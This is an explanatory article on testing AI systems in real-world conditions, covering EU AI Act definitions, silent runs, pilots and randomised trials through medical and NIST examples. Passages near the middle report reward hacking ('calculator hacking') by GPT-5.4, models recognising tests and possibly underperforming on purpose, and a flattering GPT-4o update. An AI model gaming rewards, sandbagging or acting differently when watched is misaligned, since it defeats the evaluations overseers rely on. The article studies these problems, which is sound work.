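# Testing AI systems in real-world conditions, before and after release

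## What testing in real-world conditions means

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, in the days before an urgent care appointment. Google had previously tested AMIE in simulated consultations with trained actors. In this study with real patients, a physician watched every conversation over a shared screen and could stop it if necessary. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that no physician had to stop a conversation.

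Testing in real-world conditions, or field testing, means trying an AI system for a limited time on real people, cases or places, for the use its makers intend. A laboratory test is any evaluation on stored data, set prompts, a simulation or a closed site. People run field tests because they can't tell from a good laboratory result how the system will handle, for example, a patient who wants to discuss something other than the complaint they booked the appointment for. Researchers in the Boston study had to exclude two participants who did this.

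The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines testing in real-world conditions in point 57 of *Article 3*. It is a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions. The test takes place outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, and its aim is to gather reliable and robust data and to check whether the system conforms to the Act. It does not count as releasing the system if the organiser meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60.

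That proviso is legally the most important part of the definition. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of a new system. Outside a sandbox, *Article 60* lets providers test high-risk systems at any time before release, under conditions that include an approved testing plan. A provider that ignores those conditions loses the benefit of the definition and may be treated in law as having released an unfinished product. The Act does not otherwise regulate research and testing before release, but it does regulate field tests. The legislators explained in *Recital 141*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that they wanted to speed up development but recognised that such tests can affect individuals.

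"High-risk" is a legal category that covers the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, including law enforcement and border control, and certain AI systems in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the definition of field testing, but it extended Article 60 beyond the Annex III uses to also cover many of those regulated products.

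The everyday meaning of "testing in real-world conditions" is wider than the legal one. It includes tests done for reasons other than checking conformity with a European statute, such as the Boston team's, and the experiments companies keep running on their products long after release.

The Act also has terms for most of the parties to a test. A provider develops or commissions a system and releases it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. If the Boston study had fallen under EU law, Google would have been the prospective provider and the medical centre the prospective deployer. A subject is a person who takes part in the test, ordinarily after giving informed consent. Such consent must be free and specific, and the person must know everything about the test that bears on the decision. The patients were subjects, and so, on a plain reading, were the 77 clinicians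 who agreed to see them. Article 3 has no term for a bystander, someone who is exposed to a field test without being enrolled in it, such as a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car or a shopper whose face a police camera scans. A test of a private text chat exposes hardly any bystanders, but a test in a street may expose thousands.

### The usual order of evaluation

Evaluators generally begin with stored data, where mistakes do the least harm. They run the system on past cases with known answers, for instance, or on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. Then they move to simulation, in which actors or software play the users. AMIE's developers used software-simulated patients to refine the system's instructions and human actors to compare it with doctors.

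Adversarial testing, or red teaming, comes next, though developers often start it earlier. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) takes its definition from a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red teamers look for failures on purpose, so their results show that a failure is possible but give little idea of how often it will happen in ordinary use. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) say that red teaming identifies failures and field testing determines their extent in regular use. They also separate first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term outcomes of people using the system. Benchmarks can measure only first-order effects. *Reality Check* is a position paper about what evaluation lacks, and it offers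 no trial showing that field tests provide it.

In a silent run, the system processes live cases as they arrive, but its outputs affect nobody. Evaluators store the outputs and later compare them with what the staff decided or what happened. This works well for a system that reads scans or scores applications. A chatbot's conversations can't be tested this way because it needs someone to talk to, but other parts of the system can still run silently. After each chat, AMIE drew up a management plan (tests, treatment, follow-up) that neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Raters then compared it with the clinician's plan without knowing who had written which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but preferred the clinicians' plans for practicality and cost.

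The clinicians' plans were the comparator, which is what evaluators measure a system against. The comparator is usually current practice over the same period. It should be independent of the system, but here it was not fully independent. The clinicians received the chat transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before they saw the patient, so the list may have influenced some of their plans.

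A pilot is a limited test in which the outputs affect real cases. The whole Boston study was a pilot, since patients and clinicians saw what AMIE suggested. The team started with ten patients, then paused recruitment, as planned, while staff reviewed all the data and transcripts to see whether the supervision worked. The supervising physicians also had stopping rules, which are conditions fixed in advance for pausing or ending a test. The physicians were to interrupt a chat if they feared that someone would come to harm, if the exchange with AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

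Nobody invoked these rules in 100 conversations, which is encouraging, but the figure depends on who was in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, so the base rate of emergencies (the share of cases that truly were emergencies) was close to zero. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how AMIE handles an emergency.

After the pilot, the provider releases the system, often in stages, giving it to growing groups of users and checking the results before each increase. Monitoring then continues for as long as the system is in use. Companies with many users also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign people to different versions and compare the results. This sequence is a convention, and developers skip steps or go back to earlier ones after changing the system.

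### What changes at release

Under EU law, an AI system is released when it is placed on the market or put into service. A system is placed on the market when someone first makes it available in the Union in the course of business, even if it is free. It is put into service when it is supplied for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own purposes. A hospital that builds a tool and starts using it has put it into service without selling anything.

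By this point, the provider of a high-risk system must have shown that the system meets the Act's requirements (conformity assessment) and affixed the CE mark to declare that it does. From then on, the provider has to collect and review experience from actual use so that it can correct faults, which is called post-market monitoring. It also has to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the law on fundamental rights. Most of these obligations do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendment moved the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to August 2028 for regulated products.

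In practice, the main change at release is that the developer loses control over who uses the system and how. The Boston researchers admitted only adults who were already patients of the clinic, spoke English as their main language and could use a device larger than a phone. They excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. After every chat, the supervising physician stayed on the call to clear up errors, and once told a patient that AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. No clinic could have a physician do this for every user, and a provider on the open market does not choose its users nearly as carefully.

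Changing the system also has different consequences during a study and after release. After 50 conversations, AMIE had become slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. This complicated the study because the pooled results now describe two systems. For a high-risk system on the EU market, a similar swap could count as a "substantial modification" if the original conformity assessment had not foreseen it and it affected compliance.

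### Functional performance and operational effectiveness

A field test can assess functional performance, which is whether the system does its task correctly, or operational effectiveness, which is whether using the system achieves its intended purpose. Organisers often study one and report a conclusion about the other.

AMIE's task was to take a history and suggest diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues had three physicians establish each patient's final diagnosis from the records eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases, and it was first on the list in 55. This is a respectable functional result, although no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the cases.

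The purpose, however, was to prepare patients and clinicians for the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had the chance to look at the transcript or summary beforehand, so the list could not have prepared them, however accurate it was. Other clinicians found the material useful, and patients may have gained something from the conversation itself. But the study had no group of patients who went to their appointments without talking to AMIE, so it could not establish whether AMIE made visits better. It was a feasibility study and was not designed to answer that question. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system would still need to know, and finding out would require a comparison with ordinary appointments at the same clinic over the same months.

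### The duties of those who run a test

Yeung and Li (2025) draw the same distinction in a study of European police trials of live facial recognition. They propose three duties for anyone who tests AI on the public. First, the test must produce sound knowledge, which requires the organiser to state beforehand the test's purpose, the data that will count as evidence and the threshold for success. Second, the organiser must protect people from harm and wrongdoing, normally by obtaining their informed consent. Third, the organiser must obey the law, including privacy and discrimination law, which can be broken without causing visible injury.

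Poor method is also an ethical failing, because a badly designed test exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. The duty to obey the law is more separate. An organiser can design a test well, have good intentions and injure nobody, but still have had no legal power to collect the data.

The philosopher van de Poel argued in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) that introducing a new technology into society is itself an experiment, and that it must satisfy both epistemological and ethical constraints. He credits Krohn and Weyer, who wrote of "real-world experiments", and Martin and Schinzinger, whose 1983 engineering ethics textbook described engineering as social experimentation. He calls a technology experimental when there is too little operating experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass met this definition, but a new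 bridge of a familiar design does not.

Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is hard. Better prediction cannot fully solve the problem, because some effects will surprise everyone. Van de Poel therefore favours gradual introduction, in which those responsible watch for effects as they emerge and adjust the technology while they still can. The staged order of evaluation follows the same reasoning.

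Martin and Schinzinger wanted informed consent to govern such experiments. Van de Poel objected that organisers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect, and that the information a reasonable person would want may not exist yet. He also objected that requiring individual consent would give each affected person a veto, however much others would benefit. So he turned to the principles behind consent. He took three codes for research on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule), sorted their articles under four principles of bioethics, and reworked the results into sixteen conditions for technology.

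| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; 2. monitoring, with regard for privacy; 3. ability and willingness to adapt or stop; 4. containment of risks; 5. deliberate scaling up; 6. a flexible set-up that avoids lock-in; 7. no damage to resilience |
| Doing good | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit; 9. clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
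| Respect for autonomy | 10. Information for subjects; 11. approval by democratically legitimate bodies; 12. a say for subjects in how the experiment starts, runs and ends; 13. freedom to withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable subjects; 15. fair distribution of hazards and benefits; 16. reversibility of harm, or else compensation |

Van de Poel calls the list a first attempt, and much of it depends on what counts as "reasonable". His first condition requires developers to exhaust laboratory and field tests before they introduce a technology, so for him the real experiment begins at release, which is where the EU definition of a test ends. Yeung and Li ask for comparable care earlier, during the field test.

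The conditions on autonomy are the hardest to carry over. Condition 11 replaces each person's consent with a collective decision, and van de Poel admits that a majority could use it to impose sacrifices on a few. The freedom to withdraw is one of his safeguards against that. A patient in Boston could withdraw by asking to end the chat. A bystander in a street would have to take another route, which is possible only if there is one and someone has posted a sign that people can see before they come within the camera's range.

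## What laboratory tests miss and what they do better

A laboratory result applies in the field only to the extent that the cases, users and surroundings there resemble those in the test. Differences can make a system look better or worse in the laboratory than it will be in use.

### Base rates

Suppose a city builds a tool to flag faulty welfare applications for investigation (Amsterdam tested a real model for a similar purpose). The developers try it on 500 faulty and 500 sound applications from the past, because a balanced set makes both kinds of mistake easy to count. The tool catches 70% of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 26% of the sound ones. That makes 350 correct flags and 130 wrong ones, so 73% of its flags are correct.

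But only 7% of new applications are faulty. Out of 1,000 applications, the tool catches 49 of the 70 faulty ones. It also flags 26% of the 930 sound ones, or about 242. Only 49 of its 291 flags, or 17%, are therefore right, and five out of six people the city investigates have done nothing wrong. The tool works as it did in the laboratory, but more of its flags are wrong because far more of the applications are sound.

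In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the tool catches and *f* the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Overall accuracy hides the problem. In this example it rises from 72% to 74% as the base rate falls, and a tool that never flagged anyone would be 93% accurate.

An organiser who roughly knows the base rate can do this calculation before any field test, if the developer reports *s* and *f* separately. But the calculation assumes that both stay the same in the field. They may not, for instance if the faults in the test applications were unusually obvious.

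### Poorer inputs

Google's eye-screening system is the best-known case of a good model being given poor inputs. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for a reading that could take ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

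In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the system's use in 11 Thai clinics, visiting regularly over eight months to observe and interview nurses. The developers had trained the model on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. If it read the rest with 90% accuracy, it would have read only about seven in ten of all the pictures correctly.

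If the system rejected a patient's picture, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. The internet connection also slowed screening. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. A laboratory test on stored images would not reveal these problems.

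During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, which spared some patients an unnecessary trip (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The model's accuracy did hold up. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4% of cases, while the specialists who checked its readings caught 84.8%. The study excluded patients whose eyes nurses could not photograph, so it is weaker evidence of how the system handles the worst images. The system correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without sight-threatening disease, but because most patients did not have it, about one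 in five positive readings was still wrong. According to Google, the system has since supported more than 600,000 screenings around the world. The problems in the Thai clinics came from lighting, bandwidth and referral rules, and they should not count as evidence that such systems cannot read eye images.

### Users who ask and act differently

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. A chatbot relies on what users type, and their health questions often leave out important details. Someone who mentions only dizziness might have skipped lunch or be having a stroke, so a sensible reply would start by finding out which.

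Test cases tend to be much tidier than real ones. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a *Nature Medicine* study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies. The cases in that study gave exact durations and numbers of inhaler puffs, and half of them included vital signs and laboratory values. The chatbot had to answer with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), and it could not ask questions. The 51.6% figure came from 64 answers to sixteen variants of each of four cases.

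Fraile Navarro and colleagues first gave 17 new cases to five other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam format, and 70.1% of the time when the message read like a patient's and they could answer freely. The format made a large difference in one asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but did so all 25 times when it was given the same facts and could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times with letters and 25 times in prose, while both Claude models were right every time in either format.

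The team then ran Ramaswamy's own 60 cases through six models. This time the exam format scored higher, at 81.8%, compared with 78.7% for patient-style messages with free answers. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little care in 17% of exam answers but 50% of free answers. All the free answers scored as recommending too little care had advised the patient to get care the same day, which the scorers placed in category C (within 24 to 48 hours). In 60% of the free answers, the advice depended on something the patient was to check or report back, but the test ended after one message, before a patient could reply.

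These experiments involved no patients, so they do not establish how safe the chatbots are. They show that a headline failure rate can depend heavily on the answer sheet. The two parts of the study point in opposite directions, so an organiser can't correct a laboratory score by adding or subtracting a standard amount for realism.

Laboratory tests can miss how users judge a system, so someone also has to watch real people use it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) recruited 802 American adults, who held 866 conversations in the Google Health app. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot designed to prepare people for a medical appointment or to a minimally instructed one built on the same model. Participants and clinicians, who did not know which chatbot they were rating, both rated the specialised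 one higher, but the two groups' ratings were not significantly correlated. An expert who reads transcripts in a laboratory is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own judgement. User ratings are a poor substitute for expert review too, because users may like answers that are bad for them, as OpenAI learned from a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

Ratings of a conversation also don't measure what the person does next. Researchers running laboratory tests usually assume that someone will read the output and act on it, but some of the Boston clinicians had no chance to do so.

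### Surroundings that react

Laboratory tests use stored cases, which don't change in response to the system, so they miss how people and institutions adjust to it. Thai nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures that the system had rejected. Each automatic referral also added work for the specialists whose shortage was the reason for the project. In the welfare example, applicants who discover what triggers a flag may fill in the form differently, and the tool's error rates will then diverge from those measured in the laboratory.

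An AI agent's surroundings include the other software it uses to carry out tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce such surroundings at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, and could later check the forecast.

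Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (satisfying the scoring used in training without doing what the developers wanted). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from the period when it was in use, so that only the simulated environment differed from the real one. Most of the largest errors came from that environment. With a perfect copy of it, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even a simulation that uses real users' questions can produce wrong predictions if the tools around the model do not respond as they would in service.

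### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It could then behave better than usual, or worse, since nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences. It could also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

When asked, models can distinguish test transcripts from real use better than chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best. Even these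 scores depend on the set-up, since every judge rated transcripts of Claude models at work as more like real use, whatever the task.

It is less clear whether models act on the distinction. Li and colleagues did not test this, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that did. In some, researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it treat a situation as more or less like a test. This changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, researchers inserted or removed the model's written remarks about being tested, which made little or no difference to the answers of open-weight reasoning models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good safety result, but these experiments don't show how much to discount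 it.

Developers can at least look for signs that a model recognises a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam said it was being tested during safety evaluations with how often it said so during ordinary use. The rates were similar, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. A large gap would suggest that a test is contrived, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it is realistic because, as the report acknowledges, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

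Real conversations lack most of the clues that could help an AI system recognize a test. Conversations with recruited testers who work through set tasks may still contain those clues, because the testers' messages can look as artificial as a benchmark.

### The same applications at three levels of testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested applications both in the laboratory and in the field in its ARIA 0.1 pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a diet, or plan a trip.

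Every application went through model testing with scripted prompts, red teaming, and field testing by people whom NIST had recruited. The meal planner's script consisted of eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, for a coeliac and for someone who wanted them "the more raw, the better". Field testers asked about their own diets instead. Annotators judged the transcripts, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, on which higher means more risk. NIST (2025) published three examples:

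| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Field: annotators only | Field: users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 2.03 |
| TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.06 | 1.67 |

The scripts made the meal planner look much riskier than it was in the field, probably because they contained more trick requests than ordinary users made. They made the other two applications look safer than they were. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different job.

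Part of the change occurs because NIST's field scores include users' opinions, while model testing has no users. On the annotators' judgements alone, the meal planner still improves from 6.30 to 3.56 and the TV application still worsens, but only from 2.29 to 3.58. Based on users' responses, the TV application's risk score was 5 each for unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying answers, but 0 for revealing spoilers. A test that looked only for spoilers would have missed these complaints.

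These numbers are examples of a method under development, and NIST has yet to add margins of error, so small differences may mean nothing. The tests were also only partly realistic. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) refers to "quasi-real world conditions". The testers' instructions began "Suppose you want to plan a meal", and a questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook it, but they didn't have to eat it. ARIA's field testing therefore falls somewhere between a laboratory test and a field trial on real cases.

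### What the laboratory does better

NIST had good reasons to accept that compromise. It could not responsibly ask members of the public to extract private data or dangerous biological information, so it used television spoilers as a harmless stand-in. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) add in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that stand-in tasks are repeatable and let evaluators compare systems on equal terms. They call benchmarks "invaluable during model development", even though benchmarks cannot account for an application in its actual setting.

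Laboratory tests can isolate a cause because they can be repeated. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could hold the asthma case fixed, change only the form of the answer and run each version 25 times. A clinic cannot repeat a visit this way, because the patient would remember the earlier ones. Laboratory tests are also quicker and cheaper. The Boston team needed more than half a year for 100 conversations, whereas the second part of Fraile Navarro's study alone collected 2,520 answers without recruiting patients. When a developer replaces the underlying model, as Google did halfway through the Boston study, it can rerun a laboratory test on the new version straight away.

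Laboratory tests have their clearest advantage in studying dangerous and rare situations. The Boston clinic kept emergencies away from AMIE, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues could describe a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, who had gone three days without insulin. The five models called for emergency care in all 75 trials of the exam format. The case was unusually obvious, so getting it right is only a minimum requirement, but the test didn't require anyone to be ill.

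A published test can be repeated, but a model may have seen it, or something very like it, during training, and its score will then be too high. To avoid this, evaluators can write new cases or keep some secret, though their results are then less comparable with earlier ones.

Williams and colleagues compared their replayed conversations with a stress test, a set of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past, to see which better predicted how often a new model would misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half after a new release, the stress test predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, and the replayed conversations 92% of the time. OpenAI's researchers still consider traditional tests crucial for finding rare and severe failures, which a sample of ordinary conversations may not contain. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more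 accurate in 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, but it was no better on average.

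## Choosing the design of a field test

### The written question

Before choosing a design, an organiser should write down the decision that the result will inform, the main outcome, the comparator, and the level that counts as success. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, the decision was whether a screening programme could use AI to determine if a mammogram needs one radiologist or two. The outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings. The comparator was ordinary screening with two radiologists over the same period. The researchers would accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under ordinary screening.

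The organiser has to settle all this before the test starts because a field test yields many numbers, and some of them will make the system look better than it is. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed software developers on tasks with and without AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work and believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. Someone who chose the outcome after seeing the data could have reported any of these three results.

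The choice of comparator can substantially change a test's result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on stored images from British screening services. Among women attending for the first time, the system would have recalled 7.1% for further tests, about 39% fewer than the 11.8% recalled by the first human reader. But a second reader also looks at each mammogram, and a panel settles disagreements. Their joint decision, which determines whether a woman is called back, had recalled 8.5%, and the system's reduction relative to that is only about 16%.

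The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) tells evaluators to document exactly what "business as usual" consists of before the AI system is introduced, and to plan for changes to the system during the test. An organiser who has to change the test plan should record the change and the reason for it before looking at the results.

### Silent runs

A silent run is the natural first test on live cases because a wrong output can't mislead anyone. The problems it reveals can be very mundane.

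Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant with a swollen kidney has an obstruction that will need surgery. On stored images its AUROC was 0.90. On live cases it fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and more of the obstructions were on the right, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the file format, because the team had trained the model on JPEG images and the live images were PNG files. When the researchers converted the live images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

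They then retrained the model with the new cases and ran a second silent trial on other patients, in which it scored 0.91. They needed the second trial because they had used the first to fix the model, so a good score on those cases would have proved little.

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently on 9,266 cases at 12 London screening sites, which belonged to two services. They had used data from 2016 to set its threshold for recalling a woman. In 2023 the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It still ranked mammograms by suspicion as well as it had on stored images, but the threshold was wrong for the new population. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the services had gone live with the original threshold, the panels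 that settle disagreements between readers would have had far more of them to review.

The London run also had a weakness common in silent runs. When the system flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, nobody called her back, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had found a cancer that the radiologists had missed. They could count only the cancers that ordinary screening detected. Silent runs work best where researchers will learn the right answer whether or not anyone acts on the system's output.

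A silent run can't measure how staff react to an AI system, because they don't see its output. A radiologist who sees that the system has flagged a mammogram as suspicious may look harder and find a tumour. After twenty false alarms, the same radiologist may start ignoring the flags. These reactions can change the system's effect on patients even when its accuracy stays the same. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent deployment can test speed, technical reliability and accuracy on incoming cases, but can't directly establish that a tool saves pathologists time. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would cut reading time by 32%, but they simulated this on old screening records, with no radiologist working alongside the AI.

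A silent run's mistakes pose little risk to patients, but patients may lose out when the system is right and clinicians don't see its output. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem for systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without alerting clinicians. The organiser should decide beforehand whether any output is alarming enough to pass on to clinicians, and accept that doing so will spoil part of the comparison.

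Silent trials usually fail because their organisers choose poor measurements. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a university-led review of silent trials. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, and practices varied hugely. Some trials used measures with no clinical use, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A buyer who hears that a product has passed a silent trial should therefore ask which cases it processed, for how long, and what the organisers counted as passing.

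### Pilots in which a person approves each output

The next step is to show staff the outputs but let none take effect until a staff member approves it. The organiser can then see whether staff understand the outputs and have time to read them, and which ones they reject. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends DECIDE-AI, a set of guidelines for reporting early trials of this kind in medicine. Researchers who follow these guidelines describe the setting, the users, the workflow, how people interacted with the system, and any safety problems.

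A pilot without a comparison group, such as the AMIE pilot in Boston, can't show whether the system improves outcomes. If a person reviews the system's outputs, the pilot also can't show how the system would perform alone, because the results depend on both the system and the reviewer. In a medical pilot, any wrong output that the reviewer lets through puts patients at risk, and the reviewer may be blamed for it.

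Pilots of this kind typically fail when reviewers start approving outputs without checking them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, one of which documented a probable case of this bias. In another, a language model made readers of brain MRI scans faster and more accurate on average, but also led them to change some decisions wrongly. Averages and approval rates can both hide such errors. If reviewers approve 98% of outputs, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

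To tell these apart, the organiser can have reviewers record their decisions on a sample of cases before they see the system's output, then count how often they change them for the better and for the worse. Recording the first decision takes extra time, so those cases shouldn't be used to estimate workload. The supervision should also resemble what the organisation will be able to afford later, unlike in Boston, where a doctor was on every call.

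### Randomised trials of individuals: MASAI

To find out whether a system improves outcomes, the organiser needs to know what would have happened without it. In an individually randomised trial, the organiser randomly assigns each person to get the system or go without it. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the system.

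The MASAI trial enrolled women from Sweden's breast screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial tested the marks and the sorting by score together, so it can't separate their effects.

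The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due. The researchers could have finished much sooner by counting the cancers found at screening, but a programme can find more cancers by detecting some that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better measure of what screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive.

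*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the standard by more than a margin chosen beforehand. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its 20% margin because the upper end of that range was just below 1.20.

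The trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. These fell by 12%, from 93 cases to 82, and news reports tended to lead with that result, but it was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's findings are still enough for the decision about radiologists, because a health service that is short of them can gain from an equally good procedure that needs fewer readings. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

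In a statistically significant secondary result, screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with the same rate of false alarms. These percentages depend on both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which appeared later. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, or roughly 340 and 265 cancers. The improvement therefore comes more from the about 75 extra cancers found at screening than from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Whether finding the extra cancers helped the women depends on what kind they were. The European panel notes that most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit.

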